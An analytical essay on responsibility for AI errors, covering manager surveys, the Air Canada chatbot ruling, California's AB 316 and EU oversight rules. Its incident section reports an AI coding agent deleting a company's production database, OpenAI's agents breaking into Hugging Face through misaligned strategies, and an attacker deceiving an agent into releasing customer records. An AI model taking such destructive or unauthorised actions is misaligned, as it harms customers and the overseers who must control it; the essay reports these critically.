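Surveys can reach people who would have to answer for an AI's mistakes in their own jobs. One of the larger ones is Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), a yearly study by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the market research firm GBK Collective. The researchers asked more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives and business owners who is responsible when an AI agent makes a "consequential" error. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives rounded results:

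| Who is responsible | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

These answers add up to about 95%, so at most about 5% of the managers can have chosen the AI itself, if the questionnaire offered that option. If it didn't, the survey could not detect people shifting responsibility onto the AI. Either way, the managers disagreed about which people should answer for a mistake, which is a different problem from holding the AI responsible.

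The three most popular answers all name people or departments inside the company. In the lending case, one manager might name the loan officer, another the officer's boss and a third the risk department, but the bank would have the same duties to its applicants whoever was right. All three managers could also be right, because a loan officer can have a duty to report odd refusals while the risk department has a duty to check the results. People can't express that if they have to choose one answer.

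Everyone in a firm could agree that a human is responsible and still leave the quarterly report unread, if each of them thinks it is someone else's job. Suppose the employee, the manager and the risk team each decide independently who is responsible, with the same odds as the people in the survey. Each has a 75% chance of naming someone else, so the chance that all three do is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The true figure could be very different, because real colleagues talk to each other and may name their own role more or less often than an outsider would.

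Many of the managers may not have had a settled view. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that senior leaders most often respond to this question by saying they have never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Yet only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were unsure. A list of possible answers probably prompted some people to choose one they would not have thought of themselves.

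Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that only 17% of the managers let AI act autonomously, with some monitoring. Another 48% let it do work that a person must approve, and 35% use it for suggestions or drafts. When a person approves each action, it is natural to name that person or their boss as responsible. The managers' answers might change as more companies drop the approval step.

### Workers who don't know whom to call

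Ordinary workers seem less certain than managers. Startups Magazine reports that Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed workers about who is accountable when AI agents fail. The workers named the end user (20%), the IT team (18%) or the agent's creator (9%), but 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know who was.

That 39% combines people who said that nobody is responsible with people who didn't know. The first group seem to believe in a responsibility gap, or at least have stopped looking for a person to hold responsible, like some of the supervisors in the drone experiment. The second group may only need to be told whom to contact, and such people could be common. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites Asana research from 2025 in which a third of 2,025 American and British office workers didn't know whom to contact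 about a problem with AI. A loan officer who doesn't know this might feel responsible for a strange run of refusals and still not report it.

### Executives who expect the blame

Senior IT staff, by contrast, expect others to blame them. *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American IT executives that the software company Workato commissioned in May 2026. Three in four thought their company would hold IT leaders responsible if an AI agent broke internal rules, exposed data or harmed a customer. Fewer than half as many expected it to blame the vendor. Almost a quarter said others would expect them to resign or step aside after a serious public incident.

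Many of these executives have limited control over the agents. Six in ten agreed that their IT department had not formally approved most of the agents in use, and they estimated that business units and employees had deployed a third of agents without IT supervision. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a senior executive, rather than a pilot, absorbs the blame. An executive can at least ask the board for tighter rules, although getting them is harder.

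Workato has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a platform for controlling AI agents. The executives were also predicting how others would treat them, so their answers are about the responsibility they expect others to attribute to them. Expecting to have to explain themselves could make them more careful, as it did for people in the laboratory research that Schillemans and colleagues describe. It could also just make them anxious if they can't find out what the agents are doing.

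Executives disagree about who is in charge of AI even before anything goes wrong. In February and March 2026, the consultancy Pearl Meyer asked corporate leaders who was accountable for AI strategy. Fortune (2026) reports that 32% named the company's top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top executives, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 53% of board members in a Pearl Meyer survey found it consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 34% of top executives, who would presumably be making those decisions.

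Experts disagree about whether AI agents need new forms of management. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel of experts whether "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches". The review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed. Another 25% warned of "AI exceptionalism", which they thought could distract companies from holding people accountable.

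The experts' reasons don't suggest that the 69% were handing responsibility to machines, even though the panel's question assumes that an AI can be held accountable. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman, for example, argued that managers leave a human worker's limits partly to judgement, but must spell out for an agent which decisions it may take and when it must refer a case to a person. Setting those limits gives managers more work. The experts were also selected by a business journal and a consultancy, so they are not a sample of the people who supervise AI.

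### A colleague called Alex-3

None of these surveys observed what people did. A 2026 study of managers came closer by combining interviews with an experiment. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, managers and executives had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. Some were told that the documents came from an AI tool, and others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. The researchers collected 813 reliable responses and found no significant differences between the groups overall.

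The results were different for managers whose organisations already had "AI employees". Those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who thought they were checking a tool's. They also relied more on other people to review it, and shifted accountability away from themselves and towards the AI.

This evidence is unusual because the same people both assigned themselves less responsibility and took less care. But it comes from a subgroup, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance. If the effect is real, it is unclear why it would appear only in organisations that already have AI employees. Managers there may have got used to treating software as staff, or organisations that list software as staff may have had less careful managers to begin with, though that alone would not explain why the name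 mattered.

Fortune (2026) quotes Matthew Kropp of BCG as saying of the study that companies "can't let people sort of transfer the responsibility mentally". His explanation was that employees were becoming lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. But managers who ask colleagues for another review still seem to care whether the document is right. They may no longer think that finding the errors is their job, and the colleague might assume that the manager has already checked the document.

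### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The best-known case of a company appearing to blame its AI involves Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could pay full price and claim the discount later (Collard, 2026, *AI acts like an employee*). The airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

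*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. The phrase that made the case famous is therefore his paraphrase of the airline's argument. Taken literally, that argument would also have applied if a human in a call centre had made the same mistake.

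Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. The airline was shifting blame to the victim, as some mock jurors did when they could no longer blame the AI. Rivers rejected both arguments, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

It is hard to say what Air Canada as a company believed. Before the case, one of its representatives admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would update the chatbot, but whoever prepared the defence took a different position. The case is good evidence that a company will try such an argument, but fairly poor evidence that anyone at Air Canada thought the chatbot was responsible.

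### Stanford's formula

In December 2020, Stanford's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms" for leaving resident physicians out of its vaccine allocation. The algorithm was a formula that the leaders had chosen for ranking staff, and it was their duty to allocate the vaccine fairly. One director told protesting residents that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks, but that it "clearly didn't work right".

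MIT Technology Review then published the formula, a set of rules that gave people points for factors such as their age and the rate of infection in their type of job. It used no machine learning, and anyone could have worked out a score by hand, so the phrase "very complex algorithms" overstated its complexity. The difficult part was deciding which factors should count, and people had decided that. Residents scored badly partly because most of them are young and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed place of work to enter.

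Stanford's official statement was better because it took "complete responsibility" for errors in carrying out the plan, apologised to the residents and promised to revise the order of vaccination. The two statements are compatible, because someone can explain that a formula failed and still accept responsibility for using it. But "the algorithm didn't work" and "errors in carrying out the plan" both suggest that the plan itself was fine. If a formula leaves out the doctors who treat COVID-19 patients, its designers should also ask why nobody checked the list of names against who was working on the wards before announcing it.

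### A deleted database and an intrusion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. PocketOS owed those businesses a working service, whichever tools it used. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account criticising the suppliers of the coding tool and the database hosting for weak safeguards. Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and quoted its reply, which listed the safety rules it had broken.

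The agent's reply reads like a confession, but it changed nobody's position. Crane's conduct is more informative. Crane publicly blamed the suppliers while helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails, so someone can attribute much of the responsibility to other companies and still act as if the duty is theirs. The suppliers may also have deserved some of the criticism, so this is not a clear case of displacement.

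In 2026, OpenAI published an account of its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Crane could point to two suppliers, but OpenAI had no outside developer to blame because the agents were its own, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them. A company in this position can blame only the agent itself. If it writes "a rogue agent did this" instead of "our agents did this", the victim can't tell from the statement whom to contact.

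### What "rogue" explains

Journalists often call an AI agent "rogue" when it does something harmful that nobody asked for. The word distinguishes these incidents from ones in which a user ordered the harm, a difference that mattered a lot to the people who judged Henry Brown.

The word leaves out how the agent was able to do the harm. Somebody gave it access to the database, wrote its instructions and decided whether a person had to approve its actions. The cause is also often less dramatic than the word suggests. Entrepreneur reports two cases described by Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. At a large American retailer, an employee made a mistake in the instructions for an AI that answered customers' emails, and the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At an electronics company, a similar mistake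 put an 85% discount on one of its main products for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders.

The AI agent that emailed 18,000 people seems to have followed bad instructions for almost six hours while nobody noticed. Someone who read only that a "rogue AI" had sent the emails would probably imagine an agent defying its owners. In another case that Collard recounts, an attacker deceived an agent at a financial company into releasing 45,000 customer records. Calling that agent "rogue" would be no more accurate, and would draw attention away from both the attacker and the company.

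People called employees "rogue" before they used the word for software. A "rogue trader" breaks the bank's rules and hides it, so the phrase presents the bank as a victim. Barings Bank was partly a victim of Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised trading destroyed it in 1995. But Barings had also let Leeson run both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, so he controlled the records that might have exposed him. When a company calls its AI agent rogue, it borrows the idea of a disloyal employee. But the agent can't be sent to prison as Leeson could, so the only people who can be punished are those the word leaves out.

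Other labels can also mislead. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* points out that calling an agent a colleague can imply that it has its own judgement and responsibility, while calling it a tool can hide its ability to act across several systems. The article quotes Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware, who thinks accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By that standard, calling an agent "rogue" identifies what was closest to the mistake but not who is accountable for it.

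The word "rogue" may do less damage than its critics fear if it works like Dawtry and Callan's "autonomous robot" label, which did little to excuse the manager. But "rogue" also implies that nobody gave the order, which could excuse people more. Researchers could measure the word's effect by giving people the same report with and without it, and by varying whether the report describes the deployer's decisions. I expect the word to matter most when the report leaves those decisions out, as first-day news coverage often does.

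### Incidents that stay private

These cases can't be used to estimate how often responsibility shifts. They became public because Moffatt brought a claim, Stanford's residents protested, and Crane and OpenAI published accounts. In the Workato survey, more than a third of the IT executives said their company would try to settle a serious incident quietly. If they are right, many incidents will never become public.

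The missing cases could bias the evidence in either direction. Cases can go unrecorded when a company privately blames its software, and also when it apologises and pays. If Air Canada had refunded Moffatt when he first complained, the chatbot's mistake would not have appeared in this literature. Journalists are also more likely to report absurd excuses.

Public statements are an equally poor guide to what people believe. Almost a quarter of the executives Estado de Minas describes said their company would publicly blame the AI vendor for a serious incident, though they could not yet know whose fault it would be. Some may have had good reason to think the vendor's product was the weakest part of their systems, but others were probably describing how their company behaves under pressure.

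Records from before an incident are better evidence of sincere belief than statements made afterwards, because nobody yet needs an excuse. In the lending case, a press release blaming the algorithm would be weak evidence of why the manager skipped two quarterly checks. Stronger evidence would be an email the manager sent to a colleague in March, months before anyone complained, saying there was no need to look because "the model handles that".

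## Legal rules that refuse the excuse that the AI did it

Courts can reject the excuse that the AI did it without a new statute, as the Air Canada ruling showed. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for American businesses, explains that the excuse was already weak because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee caused while doing something unrelated to the job, but that argument doesn't work for a tool.

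Legislators and scholars have still proposed rules that bear on the excuse more directly. They work in four main ways.

| Rule | Effect on the excuse | What the victim must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The company answers for the AI's error as it would for an employee's | That the AI's conduct was careless and caused the harm |
| Strict product liability | The maker pays even if it was careful | That the product was defective and caused the harm |
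| Bar on pleading autonomy | The defendant can't use the excuse in court | Everything the claim already required |
| Fault shared among developers and deployers | The AI can't receive a share | That the law was broken and each company was at fault |

### An employee or a product

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrongdoing, most often an employer for an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, so the employer was liable for 64%.

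If courts treated AI systems like employees, jurors could assign the AI a share of the fault and the judge would add it to the deployer's. The three mock jurors who first assigned 15% of the fault for the leaked novel to the AI and 40% to the deployer would each have left the deployer with 55%. Nobody would have asked them to reassign the AI's share, so none of it could have gone to the author or the editor.

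Current law doesn't allow this, because an AI system cannot be at fault. Someone would also have to decide what reasonable care means for software. Some mock jurors found this easy enough (one wrote that the developer and the AI "both showed lack of care"), but judges may find it harder. And if one company built the AI and another deployed it, the court would have to decide which one counts as the employer.

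Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, however careful the maker was. A company that says "the AI did it" is therefore admitting that its own product caused the harm. Nguyen and colleagues quote the classic justification, from a 1944 opinion by the California judge Roger Traynor, that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

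No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but courts are starting to consider AI as a product. Dickinson Wright points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. A Senate bill from the same year, the AI LEAD Act, "would classify AI systems as products", according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). That classification doesn't guarantee strict liability, because at least one of the bill's grounds for suing a developer is a failure to take reasonable care, which is ordinary negligence.

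The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies strict liability to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective AI device could therefore claim under it, but the four hundred rejected applicants in the invented lending case could not.

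### California's barred defence

California's AB 316 is the rule most directly aimed at the excuse that the AI did it. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025). Most California bills take effect on the 1 January after they are signed (GovBuddy, *AB 316*), which makes the start date 1 January 2026.

The bill applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault.

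If a rejected applicant sues the bank in California, the bank can't argue that the model decided by itself to mark down people who had moved house, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this. The two excuses sound much the same, and Matthias's lift manufacturer would make both.

The difference still matters because arguing about foreseeability instead of autonomy shifts the dispute from what the model did to what the bank knew or should have known. The applicant's lawyer would then ask to see the quarterly checks and find that the manager had skipped two of them. The bank could also blame the software company, which, unlike the model, is able to pay.

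AB 316 doesn't create a new duty. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls it "narrow but targeted". If a claim requires proof of intent, the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant had it. The bill also limits only what defendants can argue in a lawsuit, so a company can still blame the algorithm in public statements.

### Colorado's shared fault

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions (SB 26-189) replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nguyen and colleagues, when someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law over a consequential decision that automated decision technology materially influenced, the court divides fault among developers and deployers based on how much each was to blame.

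If the bank's applicants won $100,000 under this rule, a court might put 70% of the fault on the bank for the skipped checks and 30% on the software company for a badly tested model. The court would assign no fault to the model, so the bank and the software company would bear all of it. But the rule covers only discrimination, so applicants unfairly marked down for moving often could use it only if the practice also amounted to illegal discrimination, perhaps because members of a protected group move more often.

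### A chairman's statement and a Senate bill

American federal officials have mostly addressed the excuse when discussing hacking by AI agents. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool, according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He also said that when AI companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems were following instructions.

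Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its existing powers, but they are not a rule. They also leave it unclear who should be held responsible. Reuters took them to refer to the developers who instruct agents, while Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, took them to refer to human operators. The developer and the operator can be different companies, as when a bank runs a software company's agent.

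The comparison with a tool also fits some incidents badly. OpenAI attributed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted by Dickinson Wright. If that is right, the agents were given a task, but nobody told them to break into another company. OpenAI can still be responsible for releasing agents that might do so, but that is closer to negligence than to ordering the intrusion.

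*A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. A company whose AI agent broke into a computer while looking for a shortcut may not have intended the break-in, so the Act may not cover it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would change what prosecutors and victims have to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.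 Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers.

The bill is not law. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts some bipartisan interest in AI bills but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

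### When the user has no money

Even if everyone agrees that the AI can't be at fault, the victim may not be paid. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a partial remedy. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant who was at fault, and that defendant has to recover the others' shares.

If the leaked novel causes a $100,000 loss and the jury adopts Juror C's figures, the author bears 25% of the fault, the deployer 30% and the editor who uploaded the manuscript 45%. If the editor has no money, joint and several liability lets the author collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000, and the deployer is left with a worthless $45,000 claim against the editor.

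Some states compromise by having the court divide the missing share among everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The author and the deployer would then split the editor's 45 points in a ratio of 25 to 30, and the author would collect about $54,500. The table shows what the author would receive under each of the three jurors' answers.

| | Each defendant owes its own share | Missing share divided | Joint and several liability |
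|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A (author 10%, deployer 55%, editor 35%) | $55,000 | $84,600 | $90,000 |
| Juror B (author 12%, deployer 47%, editor 41%) | $47,000 | $79,700 | $88,000 |
| Juror C (author 25%, deployer 30%, editor 45%) | $30,000 | $54,500 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability reduces the gap between Juror A's award and Juror C's from $25,000 to $15,000. The remaining $15,000 exists because Juror C assigned some of the fault to the author, and no rule about what defendants owe can remove it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has no effect when blame shifts only to the victim.

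They would apply the rule when two or more parties deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care and together caused a harm that can't be divided between them. This has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution. The EU directive also allows joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage.

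Jurors who know about joint and several liability might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the experiment, mock jurors who later learned about the rule had given the deployer no fault in 58 judgements. After learning it, they raised the deployer's fault to 10% in two of the 58. One of those changes, in the fake kidnapping case, meant that a company that had owed nothing could have to pay up to $90,000.

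This is mildly reassuring, but the test was a weak one. The researchers didn't tell jurors whether anyone could pay, because courts generally exclude such evidence. Jurors in a real trial might still guess that a scammed couple will get nothing from a fan who posts recordings online, and be more tempted to find fault with the company.

Nguyen and colleagues' proposal also depends on jurors finding the deployer careless. If a juror who had blamed the AI and not the company still assigned the company no fault after the AI was removed from the verdict form, joint and several liability would not make the company pay. Strict liability might, and so would a rule that added the AI's share of fault to the deployer's. The proposal therefore works well when users can't pay, but less well when people blame the AI and so think the company did nothing wrong.

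### "Solely responsible"

Companies can use contracts to move the cost of AI errors to their customers. Sanity, which sells software for managing website content, makes customers "solely responsible for all decisions, actions, and omissions taken in reliance on AI outputs" in its *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026). Anthropic makes users responsible for the actions its services take on their behalf. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that, from 30 October 2026, Meta's terms place all responsibility for AI errors on its business customers.

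A contract binds only the parties to it. The rejected applicants never agreed to the software company's terms, so those terms don't stop them from suing the company. But the contract between the bank and the software company can change who bears the loss. Suppose a Colorado court orders the bank to pay $70,000 and the software company $30,000. If the bank promised to cover the software company's losses, and the promise is enforceable, the bank ends up paying all $100,000.

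The software company then has less reason to test its model properly. The bank has more reason to want it tested, but can't retrain the model itself. It could in theory negotiate for better testing or a lower price, but many customers get no chance to negotiate. Meta, for example, treats continued business use of its products as acceptance of its terms, and a company that disagrees has to stop using them for business.

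A "solely responsible" clause might help if it makes customers more careful. It states that the bank is responsible for the model's errors, so the bank can't blame the model. But the risk manager has probably never read the clause, and it gives the developer's engineers a reason to think that errors are somebody else's concern.

Some suppliers have a better case for limiting their promises. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may have no say in when the model changes and no way to test everything it might do. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* suggests dividing the risk according to what each party controls. A supplier may reasonably refuse to guarantee the model's behaviour, but it controls how it protects customers' data, what its agents are allowed to do and what records they leave. Cloud computing suppliers at first made a similar argument, comparing a failure at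 a big cloud company to a power cut, but the industry eventually settled on sharing responsibility.

Legislators could also restrict contracts that limit liability. The contents list of the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

### Paying for what one can't control

Critics object that these rules make companies pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. If Matthias is right that nobody controls a machine that keeps learning, strict liability seems to punish companies that did nothing wrong.

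One reply is that strict liability settles only who pays, so a manufacturer can owe compensation without deserving blame. This reply is convincing for insurable losses but not for prison sentences, which Murphy said the heads of big AI companies should face. As MeriTalk describes the bill, however, it would make developers criminally liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards, so it wouldn't punish people for what they couldn't have known.

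Joint and several liability raises a harder version of the problem, because Nguyen and colleagues would apply it to users as well as deployers. Suppose a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the neighbour with the deleted business records, 50% to the AI company, and 10% to the restaurant owner who asked for a faster website. If the AI company goes bankrupt, the restaurant owner owes the full $60,000 that the two defendants would have shared. This would turn the user into something like Elish's moral crumple zone. Legislators could avoid this by applying the rule only to companies that deploy AI, or only to defendants with more than a small share of the fault.

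The other main objection is that fear of liability makes companies too cautious. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Ferguson once made a similar argument. In 2024, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls, he objected to an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that penalising a developer for its customers' possible misuse could discourage innovation. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their own proposal may slow smaller companies.

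Too much caution would also harm people. If the bank gave up a model that was mostly better than its loan officers, it might wrongly refuse more people than it did with the model, and they couldn't sue anyone over the decision to drop it. But ordinary compensation is limited to the victims' harm, so a company that pays for all of that harm still has reason to use an AI whose benefits to the company are larger. Over-caution is more likely when penalties exceed the harm, when a company must pay for other people's carelessness, or when most of the AI's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Nobody knows how large the effect would be.

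### Whether a rule changes a feeling

AB 316 has no direct effect on a manager who writes to a colleague that "the model handles that", because the manager isn't pleading a defence. There is also some reason to doubt that restating the law would help. Many of the mock jurors who had blamed the AI stopped listing it as responsible, but didn't conclude that the company should answer for the AI's share.

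The jurors, though, were deciding about strangers, while a manager who learns about a liability rule learns something about their own future. Research on felt accountability suggests that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. If the manager first hears about the rule from the bank's lawyers, after the newspaper story, it is too late for it to have this effect.

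Law can also make a company more careful without changing how anyone feels. Suppose a $700 safeguard would cut the chance of the novel leaking by one percentage point, and the deployer expects a verdict like Juror C's. If the deployer would owe only its own share, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by $300, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Under joint and several liability, the reduction would be $750, so it has a financial reason to buy it.

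But the company still needs somebody to install the safeguard and notice when it stops working. The bank's lawyers would have to turn a rule about who pays into a task that a particular manager recognises as theirs. To test how much the rule itself contributes, researchers could ask managers to review a model's decisions, tell a random half beforehand that their company can't blame the AI in court, and compare how responsible the two groups feel and how many errors they catch.

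## Roles, interfaces and language that keep people feeling responsible

The bank in the lending case could start to turn its legal duty into somebody's task by writing down whose job it is to notice when the model refuses the wrong people.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends allocating duties in this way in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that use AI agents, because accountability becomes diffuse when many parties are involved in an agent. In one of its examples, the Singapore office of the accountancy firm PwC uses three linked agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the tool suits its purpose and stays accountable for its responsible use, including human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the model, and whoever uses a draft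 has to check it first.

No experiment seems to have compared organisations with and without named owners. PwC describes its roles but doesn't report whether they caught more errors. The London School of Innovation article *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) argues that named roles work better than committees, but it offers no data either. The indirect case for named owners is reasonable, because people who share a decision tend to feel less responsible for it. Naming an owner also at least settles who should answer for an AI's mistake, which the managers in the Wharton survey disagreed about.

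### Time, information and the power to stop the model

Naming a manager as the owner of a model does little good if the manager can't do the job. Suppose the model refuses 1,200 applicants a quarter, 100 of them wrongly, and reading a file properly takes ten minutes. A manager with two spare hours can read 12 files and should expect to find one wrongful refusal, which will look like a one-off. With 17 hours, the manager can read 100 files and should find about eight, enough to notice if all eight applicants had moved house often. The manager also needs access to the files themselves, not just a summary from the software company, and the power to suspend the model.

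A serious objection to naming one person as the owner is that it creates a scapegoat. Arnestad and colleagues found that people get extra blame for control they have only in theory. An owner who has the title but little time for the job would face this extra blame while having little control in practice.

The best protection is a right to object on the record. If the manager writes that two hours isn't enough and the head of lending refuses to allow more, the head of lending has to answer for the unread files. This works only if investigators read the record and the bank doesn't punish people for objecting.

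Naming an owner could also make everyone else less watchful. A loan officer who knows that the manager is responsible for the problem may stop mentioning odd refusals, so the officer needs a smaller, explicitly assigned duty to report them. Roles can also go out of date. LSI describes models whose output begins as advice and gradually becomes policy because staff stop challenging it, without anyone deciding that it should.

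### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list doesn't include time, though "support" could perhaps cover it.

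Neither rule applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. An amending regulation that came into force six days before that date delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including models that assess people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

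So nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works, but older experiments give some reason for doubt. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

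The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and the instruments were always right. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that its directions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Awareness that a system makes mistakes is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. (The aid was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.)

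Adding a second person may not help much either. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Checking separately may work better than watching a screen together.

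*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers, which leaves it poorly equipped to address how design and context cause over-reliance. That context includes a bank's workload targets, which the developer doesn't set.

Many policies let a government use an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that if people can't oversee the algorithm as intended, this condition reduces scrutiny of it and leaves its problems in place. Blame also shifts from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the front-line staff who were meant to catch its errors, which would make those staff moral crumple zones.

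Green was writing about governments, three years before the AI Act became law. The Act addresses part of the criticism by requiring a real power to override, but Article 14 calls for "effectively overseen" systems without specifying how many errors an overseer should catch. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that people can oversee it. A bank could get such evidence by slipping files with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary cases.

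### What an override rate can't show

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent does, and how long they take. Reviewers who rarely intervene or who respond very quickly may be rubber-stamping.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose the lending model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides those 20, a rate of 2%. A careless reviewer who overrides 20 cases at random has the same rate but catches only 0.4 errors on average. Planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches would show the difference.

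Human checks on every decision also get harder to keep up as agents work faster, according to the technology chief of the Singapore government agency GovTech, writing in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* IMDA suggests saving human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It gives the example of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles 60% of its IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

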